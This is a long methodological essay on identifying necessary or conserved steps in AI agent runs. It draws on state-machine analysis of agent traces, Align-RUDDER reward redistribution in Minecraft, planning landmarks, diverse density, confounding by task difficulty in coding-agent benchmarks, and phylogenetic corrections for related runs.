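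The probabilities of the arrows were more informative, because failed runs took more unlikely transitions. A classifier that used features based on these probabilities, as well as features such as error rates and message lengths, reached an AUC of 0.80 on SWE-agent and 0.94 on a customer service dataset. The strongest feature on SWE-agent was whether the run reached submission, which 94.8% of successful runs and 55.7% of failed runs did. Submission is a poor explanation of success, because a stuck agent may never submit.

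The project also used the machine to flag failing SWE-agent runs before they finished. On average, it flagged a run about a third of the way through, and 85.9% of the flagged runs failed. But 84% of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have been almost as precise.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each. They used the Alergia algorithm, which merges states only if similar events follow them, so the same label can have several states depending on what came before. In the state machine for one computer, after the agent discovered it could run any command as administrator, it used this immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring.

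To explain the successes, they kept only the paths that led to success and removed the loops. For one computer, this reduced the machine from 57 states to 7 and pointed to reading the command history as the crucial step. For another, they merged each loop into a single state, which reduced the machine from 41 states to 7. But one merged state included reading a file that was important for success, so simplifying a machine can hide the step an auditor is looking for.

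They then tested whether the machines contain useful knowledge by turning them into hints for two smaller language models. Each model made 60 attempts with each type of hint.

| Hints | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common steps leading to success | 1 | 7 |
| One suggestion at a time, based on the current state | 17 | 23 |

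The list of common steps, which resembles a consensus sequence, did not reliably help. Suggestions that depended on the current state worked much better for both models. Some of that improvement may have come from the step-by-step hints also discouraging repetition and detecting dead ends. The test shows that the guidance as a whole was useful, but not which suggested steps were necessary.

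## A test on reinforcement learning tasks whose necessary steps are known

A list of conserved steps from coding agents is hard to check because nobody knows in advance which steps a repair requires. In a game or a planning problem, the rules determine which steps are necessary. For example, *CausalMACE* (2025), a paper on teams of agents in the video game Minecraft, notes that a player needs an iron pickaxe to obtain a diamond, and three iron ingots to craft the pickaxe. If a method aligned runs that mined a diamond and did not identify getting the pickaxe as a conserved step, it would have missed a necessary step.

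A list of necessary steps can easily be wrong even when the task's rules are known. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) gives ten milestones for mining a diamond from scratch, but adds that agents don't have to reach them in strict order. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), one of the agents tested sometimes got iron from loot chests or exploding monsters, so an agent can craft the pickaxe, which requires iron, without mining any.

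### Delayed rewards

Patil and colleagues designed Align-RUDDER to speed up learning when the reward comes only at the end of a run. The agent then has to work out which of its many actions earned the reward. In the earlier treasure example, those actions were taking the key and unlocking the door.

The Q-function gives the total future reward an agent can expect after taking a certain action in a certain state. It is flat for most of a run and jumps when the agent completes a subtask. Suppose the treasure gives a reward of 1, and the agent's chance of getting it is 20% at the start, 50% once it has the key, and 100% once it has unlocked the door. The Q-function then rises by 0.3 at the key and by 0.5 at the door. Reward redistribution gives the agent these increases as reward as soon as they occur.

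In practice, nobody knows the Q-function beforehand. An earlier method, RUDDER, estimates its jumps with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The LSTM needs many examples, including some with low rewards. Align-RUDDER replaces the network with an alignment of a few successful demonstrations.

### From an alignment to a reward

Align-RUDDER has five steps:

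1. Define the events by clustering states, or changes between consecutive states. There should be only about 20 types, because with many more, a good alignment is hard to distinguish from a random one.
2. Set the match scores. Aligning event *i* with itself scores 1/*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations. Aligning two different events scores a constant, usually a small negative number.
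3. Align the demonstrations with ClustalW, a progressive alignment program for proteins. Each event type gets the letter of an amino acid, and gaps cost nothing.
4. Turn the alignment into a position weight matrix. Event *i* in column *t* scores ln(*q*ᵢₜ/*p*ᵢ), up to a scaling factor, where *q*ᵢₜ is the event's frequency in that column.
5. Redistribute the reward. After each event in a new run, align the run so far with the matrix and pay the agent for any increase in the score.

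The payment after event *t* is

*R*ₜ₊₁ = *C* × [*S*(*τ*ₜ) − *S*(*τ*ₜ₋₁)]

where *S*(*τ*ₜ) is the alignment score of the run up to event *t*. The constant *C* is the demonstrations' average reward divided by their average total score, so it converts scores into rewards. A final payment makes up the difference between the run's original reward and the sum of the payments so far. An agent that collects 0.6 along the way but never gets the treasure therefore loses 0.6 at the end.

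Under the 1/*p* rule, an event that makes up 1% of the demonstrations counts ten times as much as one that makes up 10%. Under the logarithmic version derived in the appendix, it would count only twice as much. Rarity raises an event's score, as it does with relative entropy, without making the event more important. In the eight invented successes, matching two reproduction scripts (P) scores 7.8 and matching two edits (E) scores 4.7. If *q* is the share of the eight runs with the event in that column, P scores ln(0.75 × 47/6) = 1.77 in the matrix and E scores ln(47/10) = 1.55. An agent trained on this matrix would get more reward for writing the script, which two successful agents skipped, than for making the edit that fixes the bug.

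### Keys, chests and rooms

The first test used a one-dimensional world in which the agent has 32 time steps to collect a key and open a chest. Patil and colleagues learned the reward redistribution from 2, 5 or 10 episodes and tested it on 1,000 others. Align-RUDDER detected the key events at an average rate of 0.96, compared with 0.46 for the LSTM.

An event counted as detected if its redistributed reward was above the average for the run, which is an easy threshold to pass if most steps receive almost no reward. The detection rate also doesn't include false alarms, so a method that rewarded several useless steps as well could still reach 0.96. The result therefore shows only that alignment rarely misses a necessary step in a very simple task.

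The next two tests used grid worlds, one with four rooms and one with eight. The agent has to leave the first room through a portal, and doors connect the other rooms. The portal's entrance can be in any of 20 places, so copying the demonstrations isn't enough. Over 100 trials, the researchers counted how many episodes each method needed to reach 80% of the demonstrations' average reward.

With ten or fewer demonstrations, Align-RUDDER learned significantly faster than all four competing methods in both worlds. With 50 or 100, it had no significant advantage over two of them. A smaller experiment in the four-room world, with ten trials per setting, shows how the number of demonstrations and event types affected Align-RUDDER:

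| Maximum number of event types | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,782 episodes | 2,378 | 7,624 | 18 | 14 |
| 5 | 4,462 | 1,277 | 7,892 | 19 | 14 |
| 8 to 15 | 985 | 1,417 | 1,372 | 19 | 14 |

The averages for few demonstrations are evidently noisy, since ten demonstrations often gave worse results than five. Still, an alphabet that was too small usually slowed learning a lot. With 50 demonstrations the alphabet hardly mattered, probably because the agent starts out by imitating the demonstrations and needs little further guidance.

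Patil and colleagues report that the redistributed reward picked out subtasks such as reaching a door or the portal, which are necessary in these worlds. But their main results are about learning speed, which is only indirect evidence that the alignment found the right steps.

### Mining a diamond

For Minecraft, Patil and colleagues had 117 demonstrations by human players, 67 of which obtained a diamond. They aligned the ten shortest of these. After they removed very large clusters and merged small ones, 19 event types remained, all changes in the player's inventory. The positions with the highest redistributed rewards divided the task into 31 subtasks. They trained a separate sub-agent for each subtask, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

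The complete agent mined a diamond in 0.1% of attempts, which required an average success rate of about 80% on each of the 31 subtasks. At 50% per subtask, it would have mined one about once in two billion attempts. Align-RUDDER received a reward only for the diamond. A 2019 competition on the same task also offered intermediate rewards that hinted at the subtasks, but no team obtained a diamond.

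The 31 subtasks can't all be different steps, because there are only 19 event types. Some repetition is necessary, since the pickaxe takes three ingots. The agent's rare successes show that completing the subtasks can lead to a diamond, but not that every subtask is needed.

The 0.1% figure no longer reflects what agents can do. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) presented an agent that learned from online videos and, after further training, crafted a diamond pickaxe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presented the third version of Dreamer, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. It received intermediate rewards and, according to Scientific American, took about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. A later version by Hafner and colleagues learned only from recordings of human play and obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long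 episodes.

Agents built on language models are now far more successful, although they act through ready-made tools rather than mouse and keyboard. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, tested such agents with tools that could use only what the agent had seen. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs, and the strongest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 72%. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (October 2026) reported that four agents with no assigned roles or prescribed plan had defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in just over 27 hours.

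*EviCraft* also shows how a tool can hide a necessary step from the trace. Standard Minecraft tools can read the positions of buried ores, and with them the three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. When Yi and colleagues allowed only the tools to read hidden positions, 737 of one model's 851 tunnelling calls returned the target's coordinates before the agent had broken any blocks. The search for the diamond happens inside the tool, so an auditor who aligned the agents' actions might not find searching among the conserved steps.

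### What happens to a wrongly conserved step

Reward redistribution doesn't change which policy, or way of acting, is best. Patil and colleagues take this theorem from the original work on RUDDER. It holds because the final reward brings each run's total back to what it was before redistribution. Suppose all ten players happened to place a torch, and the matrix assigns a reward of 0.1 to this step. An agent that finds a diamond without placing a torch misses the 0.1 at first, but gets it at the end.

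This protects the agent but makes training a weak test of the conserved steps. Rewarding the torch may slow learning but does not change the best policy, so the mistake can go unnoticed. An auditor who saw slow learning could not tell whether a useless step, a poor alignment or a difficult task caused it.

The alignment can't expose the mistake either, because in a set of successes the torch looks just as universal as the pickaxe.

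Align-RUDDER also assumes that the demonstrations share a strategy. ClustalW's guide tree can separate groups with different strategies, and the program then aligns each group separately. If the demonstrations have no events in common, the alignment may fail, in which case the agent gets its reward at the end, as before. Using the ten shortest demonstrations probably made a common strategy more likely, since short runs contain few detours. But short runs are also more likely to take the same shortcut, which can then look necessary.

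### Landmarks: facts that every valid plan must include

In AI planning, a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting point to a goal. Planning researchers have an exact definition of what all successes must share, which they call a landmark. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, describe a task by its possible actions, its initial facts and its goals. A fact *L* is a landmark if every sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that achieves the goals makes *L* true at some point:

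*L* ∈ Result(*I*, ⟨*a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ⟩) for some *i* from 0 to *n*

Here *I* is the set of initial facts, and Result gives the facts that are true after the first *i* actions. The definition covers every possible plan, whereas an alignment covers only the recorded successes. If a task has no solution, every fact is a landmark, because there is no plan to serve as a counterexample. An auditor with very few successful runs has a similar problem, since almost any step can appear in all of them.

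Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a plan exists at all, and no known algorithm can do either quickly in every case. As *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) explains, most programs therefore look for only some of the landmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues use a quick test for facts that are not true at the start:

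1. Remove every action that makes *L* true.
2. Assume that the remaining actions never undo anything, so that any fact stays true once an action has made it true.
3. Check whether the goals are still achievable. If they are not, *L* is a landmark.

The assumption in step 2 makes the check fast and can only make the task easier. If the goals can't be reached in the easier version, they can't be reached in the real one either. Every landmark the test confirms is therefore real, though the test may miss some.

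This matters because the program that proposes candidates can be wrong. In one example, a traveller can get from A to D through E, or by a longer route through B and C. The program proposes E as a landmark because it considers only the earliest way to reach D. The test rejects E because D is still reachable through B and C. Aligning only the shortest successful runs can lead to the same error, and Align-RUDDER has no second stage to correct it.

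Every traveller must pass through E or C, although neither is a landmark on its own. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) calls a set of facts a disjunctive landmark if at least one of them must become true. For a coding agent that has to locate a fault, searching the code and reading an error message could form such a set.

Landmark tests require a complete description of what each action needs and changes. Planning problems include one, but a software repository with its tests, tools and libraries does not, so an auditor of coding agents usually needs a removal test instead.

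### Bottlenecks in successful and failed runs

A bottleneck in reinforcement learning is a state that agents pass through on the way to many others, such as a doorway between two rooms. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for bottlenecks by comparing successful runs with failed ones. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for dividing tasks into subtasks, gives their score for a state *s* as

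DD(*s*) = Π *P*(*s* ∈ *τ*) over successful runs × Π [1 − *P*(*s* ∈ *τ*)] over failed runs

where *P*(*s* ∈ *τ*) is the probability that run *τ* contains the state. A high score, or diverse density, means that the state occurs in the successes and not in the failures. States above a chosen threshold become subgoals.

The next table applies all three approaches to the invented data, treating each event as a state. For diverse density, *P* is 0.9 if a run contains the event and 0.1 otherwise, so that one exception doesn't reduce the score to zero. The landmark results assume that only an edit can change the code, that agents may edit without reading first, and that the grader checks only submitted work.

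| Event | Align-RUDDER's matrix score | Landmark | Diverse density |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: search | 1.59 | no | 0.0000005 |
| R: read | 1.77 | no | 0.00004 |
| P: reproduction script | 1.77 | no | 0.00004 |
| E: edit | 1.55 | yes | 0.00004 |
| T: test | 1.65 | no | 0.03 |
| U: submit | 1.77 | yes | 0.00004 |

Diverse density singles out testing, because three of the four failed runs lack it. It gives editing the same low score as the reproduction script, although no agent can fix the bug without an edit. Editing scores low because the failed agents edited the code too, and each failed run that contains a step lowers that step's score. In the treasure example, an agent that took the key but never reached the door would lower the key's score. Diverse density is therefore better at finding differences between successes and failures than at finding necessary steps.

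The landmark column has the opposite weakness. Testing isn't a landmark because a lucky first edit can succeed without it, but an agent that tests its work may still succeed far more often. The matrix score hardly distinguishes the events, and it is lowest for the edit.

Diverse density also requires someone to classify every run as a success or failure. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Stolle and Precup avoided this in 2002 by looking for states that agents visit repeatedly while solving many different tasks. This works for doorways, which stay in the same place whatever the goal. For language model agents, a step that recurs across many tasks could just as well be a habit or a requirement of the scaffold.

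*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) argues that bottlenecks may not be critical for success, because an agent that takes a wrong turn at a doorway can often walk back. It instead proposes measuring how much the expected reward varies with the agent's action in a given state. A useful subgoal also doesn't have to be a bottleneck. *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery* (2019) divides expert runs into groups of states that follow each other in time, and finds helpful subgoals even in tasks without bottlenecks.

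Newer studies still often use small grid worlds, where the doorway is easy to see and the answer easy to check. *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (2024) detected the doorway between two rooms after some episodes of exploration. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) mapped where trained agents' learned behaviour led from each position in an 8 × 8 grid with a narrow passage. For one goal near the passage, most runs failed because the agents hit walls or got stuck elsewhere, so even a goal close to a known bottleneck can be hard to reach.

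## Comparing successes with failures on the same task

In the invented data, diverse density singled out testing because it used the failed runs. Simply counting the runs that contain each event shows the same difference.

| Event | Eight successes | Four failures |
|---|---|---|
| S: search | 6 | 4 |
| R: read | 8 | 4 |
| P: reproduction script | 6 | 2 |
| E: edit | 8 | 4 |
| T: test | 8 | 1 |
| U: submit | 8 | 4 |

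R, E, T and U look equally important among the successes, but R, E and U also occur in every failure. Only T clearly separates the two groups. It occurs in the same nine runs as the pair ET, so Fisher's exact test gives it the same p-value, 0.018. Correcting for six labels raises this to 0.11.

Like diverse density, this comparison misses the importance of editing. If every run contains a step, there are no runs without it to compare.

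Something similar happens with real agents. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) checked whether three coding agents had changed the same files as the human developers who fixed each bug. The agents had done so in 92% to 97% of successful runs, but also in 59% to 81% of failed ones. The researchers call finding the right file necessary, but in 3% to 8% of successful runs the agents had not done so. It is not sufficient either. *Beyond Resolution Rates* describes 12 tasks that needed only a small fix but that none of 19 agents solved, even though the best agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10.

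### How much "all" can show

If a share *m* of all successes lack a step, the chance that *n* independent successes all contain it is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest *m* that is still compatible with the data, at 95% confidence, is

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For eight successes out of eight, this gives the 31% mentioned earlier. The limit falls to 9.5% with 30 successes and to 1% with 299, but it never reaches zero. A step that even 1% of successes lack is not necessary, unless those runs passed only because of a grading error.

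The same formula applies to runs without a step. None of the three invented runs without a test succeeded, but such runs could still have a success rate of up to 63%.

### Task difficulty as a confounder

A confounder influences both a step and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if the step has no effect. With agents, the most obvious confounder is task difficulty. Agents tend to search more, edit more and fail more on hard tasks, so pooling runs from all tasks can make searching and editing look harmful.

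Earlier studies of coding agents often pooled tasks in this way. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Bouzenia and Pradel picked 40 runs at random for each agent, without matching successes and failures by task. For RepairAgent, failed runs averaged 40 rounds and successful ones 22. But RepairAgent stops only when it finds a fix or reaches its 40-round limit, so the failed runs were long because the agent had not found a fix.

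The data in *Beyond Resolution Rates* allow a better comparison, because 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents covered eight scaffolds and 14 models, and produced 9,374 runs, with a few missing for three of the agents. The researchers compared successes with failures in two ways:

- **Same agent, different tasks.** For every one of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer, by 14% to 112%.
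- **Same task, different agents.** On 416 tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed. Here successful runs were longer, with an average of 44.0 steps compared with 39.6, and they were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%).

The second comparison could not use the other 84 tasks, because no agent solved 55 of them and every agent solved the remaining 29.

Both results can hold even if length has no effect on success. Suppose a strong agent always takes ten steps more than a weak one, and both take longer on harder tasks:

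| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 40 steps, success | 50 steps, success | 60 steps, failure |
| Weak agent | 30 steps, success | 40 steps, failure | 50 steps, failure |

Each agent's failures are longer than its successes. But on the medium task, the only one with both outcomes, the successful run is longer. The first comparison confounds length with task difficulty, and the second confounds it with the agent's ability. In the real data, all 19 agents took more steps on harder tasks.

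Difficulty can also make a poor predictor of failure look good. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one Django task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A program could rate every attempt at the second task as likely to fail without looking at the runs. Its AUC would be 0.90 across all 20 attempts but 0.50 within each task.

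This matters a lot in practice because more than 99.9% of the success-failure pairs in their data came from different tasks or different models. On 80,036 SWE-agent runs, a predictor that used only the same model's failure rate in its other attempts at the task reached an AUC of 0.945. The classifier in *Automata from Agent Traces*, which used features of the runs themselves, reached 0.80 on a smaller set of SWE-agent runs. A high AUC across many tasks is therefore weak evidence that a pattern in the runs matters.

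### Strategies of more successful agents

Since length was ambiguous, *Beyond Resolution Rates* used its thirteen labels to examine how agents divided up their steps. It then calculated how strongly each habit correlated with the share of tasks an agent solved.

| Habit | Rank correlation across 19 agents |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
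| Spending more of the run on validation | +0.50 |

The first two rows largely measure the same habit, because an agent that waits before editing has fewer edits among its first ten steps. The third correlation is uncertain. With only 19 agents, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.8. Even that range assumes the agents are independent, but several share a model or a scaffold.

These correlations compare different agents, so any other difference between strong and weak models could explain them. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately and solved 15% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step and solved nearly 80%, but it is a much newer and more capable model. Reading before editing may well help, but we can't tell from these data whether Claude 3 Opus would have solved more tasks if it had read more code first.

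An agent combining the Trae scaffold with a Doubao model solved 78% of the tasks and used only 0.1% of its steps for validation. SWE-agent with GPT-4 used 13% of its steps for validation and solved 23%. Unless the labelling rules missed the Trae agent's tests, validation is not necessary for most of these tasks, however common it is among other successful agents.

### Repeated attempts by the same agent

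To hold the task and the agent fixed, an auditor needs several runs of one agent on each task. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a dataset of this kind, with 258,134 runs on 51,201 tasks. All the runs used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, with four or eight runs planned for each task.

An analysis of this dataset gives its size as 413,278 traces, but that figure counts the 155,144 successes twice. Its comparisons use only the distinct runs, pairing successes with failures on the same task. For each feature, it takes the pairs in which only one run has the feature and calculates the concordance, which is the share of those pairs in which the failed run is the one with the feature (or the successful run, if the feature is supposed to help). A concordance of 50% is no better than guessing.

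Most of the apparent differences disappeared under this control. The failed run had more shell commands in 70% of random pairs from different tasks, but in 53% of pairs from the same task. Six of the more than 30 features tested passed both a significance test on the pooled runs and a concordance threshold of 55%. The table shows four of them, based on 77,169 runs.

| Sign of failure in the first 30% of the run | Concordance | Pairs |
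|---|---|---|
| Edits to three or more files | 63.7% | 2,428 |
| An identical command run twice | 59.6% | 6,510 |
| More than five commands other than tests | 57.5% | 11,369 |
| Tests make up less than 40% of commands | 56.3% | 12,286 |

Small samples gave misleading results even with matched tasks. In a first sample of 2,000 runs, testing before installing dependencies looked like the best sign of success, with a concordance of 65.4%, but its concordance fell to 53.7% in the full data.

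Concordance makes the remaining differences look larger than they are because it ignores pairs in which both runs or neither run has the feature. If each such pair counts as half a correct answer, as ties do in an AUC, the 63.7% concordance for editing several files falls to at most 53%.

The 30% cutoff is also a problem because it depends on how long the run turns out to be. Failed runs in this part of the dataset averaged 72.0 steps and successful ones 56.2, so 30% covers about 22 steps in a typical failure and 17 in a typical success. The failed agents had more steps in which to edit a third file, although the gap in length is probably smaller between attempts at the same task.

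Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoided this by stopping at a fixed number of turns. They found that early behaviour was a poor predictor of which attempt would succeed. On 67,074 other runs by the same model, in a slightly later version of the same scaffold, their classifier's within-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. On the SWE-agent runs, which came from older Llama models, it rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

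The prompt also makes the link between early testing and success harder to interpret. Together AI told the agent to run the existing tests before exploring the code, and to write a reproduction script before fixing anything. Attempts with early testing may have succeeded more often because testing helps, or because an agent that follows one instruction is more likely to follow the others in the same attempt.

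### When the outcome causes the step

In the CoderForge data, testing between edits was slightly more common in the failed run of a pair, probably because agents test more when they are already having trouble. An agent whose first fix works doesn't need a second edit, while an agent whose fix fails keeps editing and testing.

Success can produce steps in the same way. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) studied agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. They had a language model summarise 2,981 runs by Gemini 3 Flash without showing it the outcomes; 701 of the runs had passed. Language models then identified 15 recurring patterns in the summaries and checked each run for them.

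| Pattern | Passed runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the work, share of runs | 91% | 70% |
| Saving or exporting, share of runs | 52% | 33% |
| Switching to another tool, share of runs | 19% | 38% |
| Retrying actions that had no effect, share of steps | 39% | 78% |
| Access problems such as failed logins, share of steps | 4% | 23% |

These figures imply that about 33% of the runs with a save or export passed, compared with 18% of the others. But telling agents to save more often would probably not close that gap. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that successful agents more often reach the final stage of the task, and an agent stuck halfway has nothing to save. They also did not match the runs by task, and only some tasks require a saved file. The figures for checking have the same problem, since an agent often checks its work after finishing it. Access problems are easier to interpret,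 because an agent that can't log in to the software usually can't do the task.

Matching on both task and agent doesn't solve this problem. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models that had attempted 108 tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the model being compared. Lee then used Jaccard similarity to measure how closely each run matched the list. This is the number of tools in both the run and the list, divided by the number in either.

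In 515 combinations of model and task, the model both succeeded and failed. For 488 of these, other model families had enough successful runs to draw up a list. The successful runs matched the list more closely than the failed ones by an average of 0.060 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077). This difference is modest, and the successes were the closer match in only 59.8% of the combinations.

Lee argues that leaving the usual tools causes failure, because attempts by the same model at the same task differ only through random sampling. However, a random mistake early in a run could cause the agent both to fail and to try unusual tools. The difference in similarity between successful and failed runs was close to zero for the first half of each run and became clear only towards the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift away from a working strategy, but the failing agents could also have already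 run into trouble and been trying something else, or have given up before using the last tools on the list.

Lee doesn't claim that the listed tools are necessary, and acknowledges that an unobserved factor could explain both the use of these tools and the outcome. To settle the question, Lee proposes copying runs three-quarters of the way through and steering one copy of each back towards the usual tools.

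### A procedure for the comparison

An auditor can put these controls together as follows:

1. Collect several attempts by each agent at each task, and keep the tasks on which the same agent both succeeded and failed. If an agent succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that *r* attempts include both outcomes is 1 − *q*ʳ − (1 − *q*)ʳ. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, this is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten.
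2. For each task and agent, calculate the share of successes that contain the step and subtract the share of failures that contain it.
3. Average these differences over the tasks. To get an interval, resample whole tasks rather than single runs, because attempts at the same task are not independent.
4. Report the size of the difference as well as its p-value, and correct for the number of steps tested. With 100,000 runs, even a difference too small to matter can be significant.
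5. Repeat the comparison using only the events before a fixed step number. If the difference appears only near the end, the outcome may have caused the step.
6. List the steps that every success and every failure contains. The comparison can't assess them, and some of them may be necessary.

If each agent attempted each task only once, the auditor can compare runs by the same agent on different tasks, then runs by different agents on the same task. If the two comparisons give opposite results, as they did for length, neither is safe to rely on.

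The twelve invented runs all attempt the same task, so the auditor only has to match them by agent. Each lineage counts as one agent, and pairing every success with every failure from the same lineage gives 14 pairs.

| Event | Only in the success | Only in the failure | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| R, P, E and U | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| T | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Before matching, P occurred in 75% of successes and 50% of failures. Matching removes that difference, because every run in lineage A contains P and no run in the other lineages does. T still favours the success in 13 of the 14 pairs. But 12 of those pairs involve the same two failed runs, A7 and A8, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent pairs.

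## False conservation from shared ancestry

Six of the eight invented successes contain a reproduction script, and all six come from lineage A. An auditor who collected runs only from that lineage would have found the script in every success, and a hundred more runs from it would probably have shown the same pattern. Biologists have the same problem with closely related species. Some of their corrections carry over to agents, but others depend on a quantity that nobody has yet measured for agents.

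### Why close relatives are weak evidence

A neutral letter of DNA shows no change with probability of about e^(−*b*). For very close relatives with *b* = 0.01, 99% of neutral letters are unchanged, so nearly everything looks conserved. With *b* = 4, only about 2% are unchanged.

*A Model of the Statistical Power of Comparative Genome Sequence Analysis* (Eddy, 2005) estimates that detecting a conserved stretch of human DNA takes about seven times as many genomes if the other species are as close to humans as baboons are, rather than as distant as mice.

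Relatedness can also make two unrelated traits look connected. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, describes a regression of brain size on body size in eight species. The species are eight independent data points if they all split from a common ancestor at the same time. But if they are four pairs of close relatives, they count as little more than four points, and the regression has about two degrees of freedom instead of six.

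Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. He simulated two traits that evolved independently of each other, and an ordinary regression still found a significant link between them (p < 0.05). Neither group showed a link on its own. The link came entirely from the difference between the two group averages, and a straight line always fits two points. He calculates that the 40 species were equivalent to about three independent data points.

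Switching to a rank-based test hardly helped, since its p-value was still below 0.065. Random sampling doesn't help either. If two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical descendants, a random sample of 50 still contains only two independent cases. A random sample of runs from an archive dominated by two models has the same problem.

Felsenstein allows one exception, for traits that respond so quickly to the current environment that ancestry has no effect on them. An agent's steps would qualify if it chose each one only to suit the task. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that coding agents tend to keep the same strategy whatever the task, so their ancestry does matter.

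### How biologists correct for relatedness

Felsenstein's solution is to compare close relatives with each other. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. The method then replaces each pair with an estimate of its ancestor and repeats the comparison further down the tree. From *n* species it obtains *n* − 1 independent differences, called contrasts. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) write that Felsenstein's article revolutionised the comparative method. But *Shedding light on the ‘dark side’ of phylogenetic comparative methods* points out that the contrasts are correct only if the tree and its branch lengths are correct.

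Sequences can be weighted without a tree. *Position-based sequence weights* (Henikoff and Henikoff, 1994) gives each sequence some weight from every column of an alignment. If a column contains *r* different labels, and a sequence's label occurs *s* times in it, the sequence receives 1/(*rs*) from that column. Sequences with unusual labels therefore count for more.

We can apply this method to the alignment of the eight invented successes, counting a gap as a label. In the reproduction column, the six runs with a P get a weight of 1/12 each, and the two without get 1/4 each. Over all nine columns, however, lineage A's share of the total weight falls only from 75% to 71%. Run A6 needed a second attempt, which makes its sequence look as unusual as C1's, so each gets about 17% of the weight. Because the method measures how different the sequences look, a random detour can have the same effect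 on the weights as a separate origin.

Three widely used programs compare the changes at each position with a neutral rate:

- GERP subtracts the observed number of changes from the number expected without selection.
- phyloP calculates how improbable it is that a neutral position would show so few changes.
- phastCons uses a hidden Markov model with a neutral state and a conserved state, in which changes are rarer. It gives the probability that each position is in the conserved state, taking neighbouring positions into account.

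The next table shows simplified versions of the first two calculations.

| Expected changes | Observed changes | Expected minus observed | Chance of so few changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 9.2% |

The first two positions are equally conserved in the ordinary sense, because neither has changed, but of these two only the second is evidence of selection. Although the third changed once, it is still much better evidence than the first.

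All three programs need a tree whose branch lengths reflect neutral change. Biologists often estimate this tree from sites in a gene where any of the four letters produces the same amino acid. *Measuring the accuracy of genome-size multiple alignments* takes its neutral tree from these sites. It repeats its calculations with all branches 100 times longer and 100 times shorter, because different parts of the genome change at different speeds.

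### How agent runs are related

Repeated attempts by one agent at one task are the most closely related runs, since they differ only by chance. Runs by different agents can share a base model, a scaffold or a prompt. They can also share demonstrations, and so inherit the same habits from the demonstrators, such as the torch in the Minecraft example.

Distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, is easier to overlook. Oderinwale measured how much pairs of agents differ in their action distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.

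| Pair of agents | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Teacher and distilled student | 0.250 |
| Models from one family, different generations | 0.518 |
| One model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

The student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on runs of its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An auditor who grouped agents by base model would put the two in separate lineages, although they were the most similar pair. Both had the same most distinctive habit, which was to create a file and then immediately run a test. Resembling the teacher apparently did little to help the student succeed, since its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns and its failed runs shared 19.3%.

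The first figure comes from a single pair, and the last apparently does too. Claude 3.5 was the only model listed with two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless. Agentless follows a fixed procedure, so 0.533 may overstate how much an ordinary change of scaffold matters.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* instead measured how often two agents both succeeded or both failed on the same task. Agents agreed on 71% to 93% of tasks when they shared a model but not a scaffold, and on 47% to 88% when they shared a scaffold but not a model. The paper concludes that the model matters more than the scaffold.

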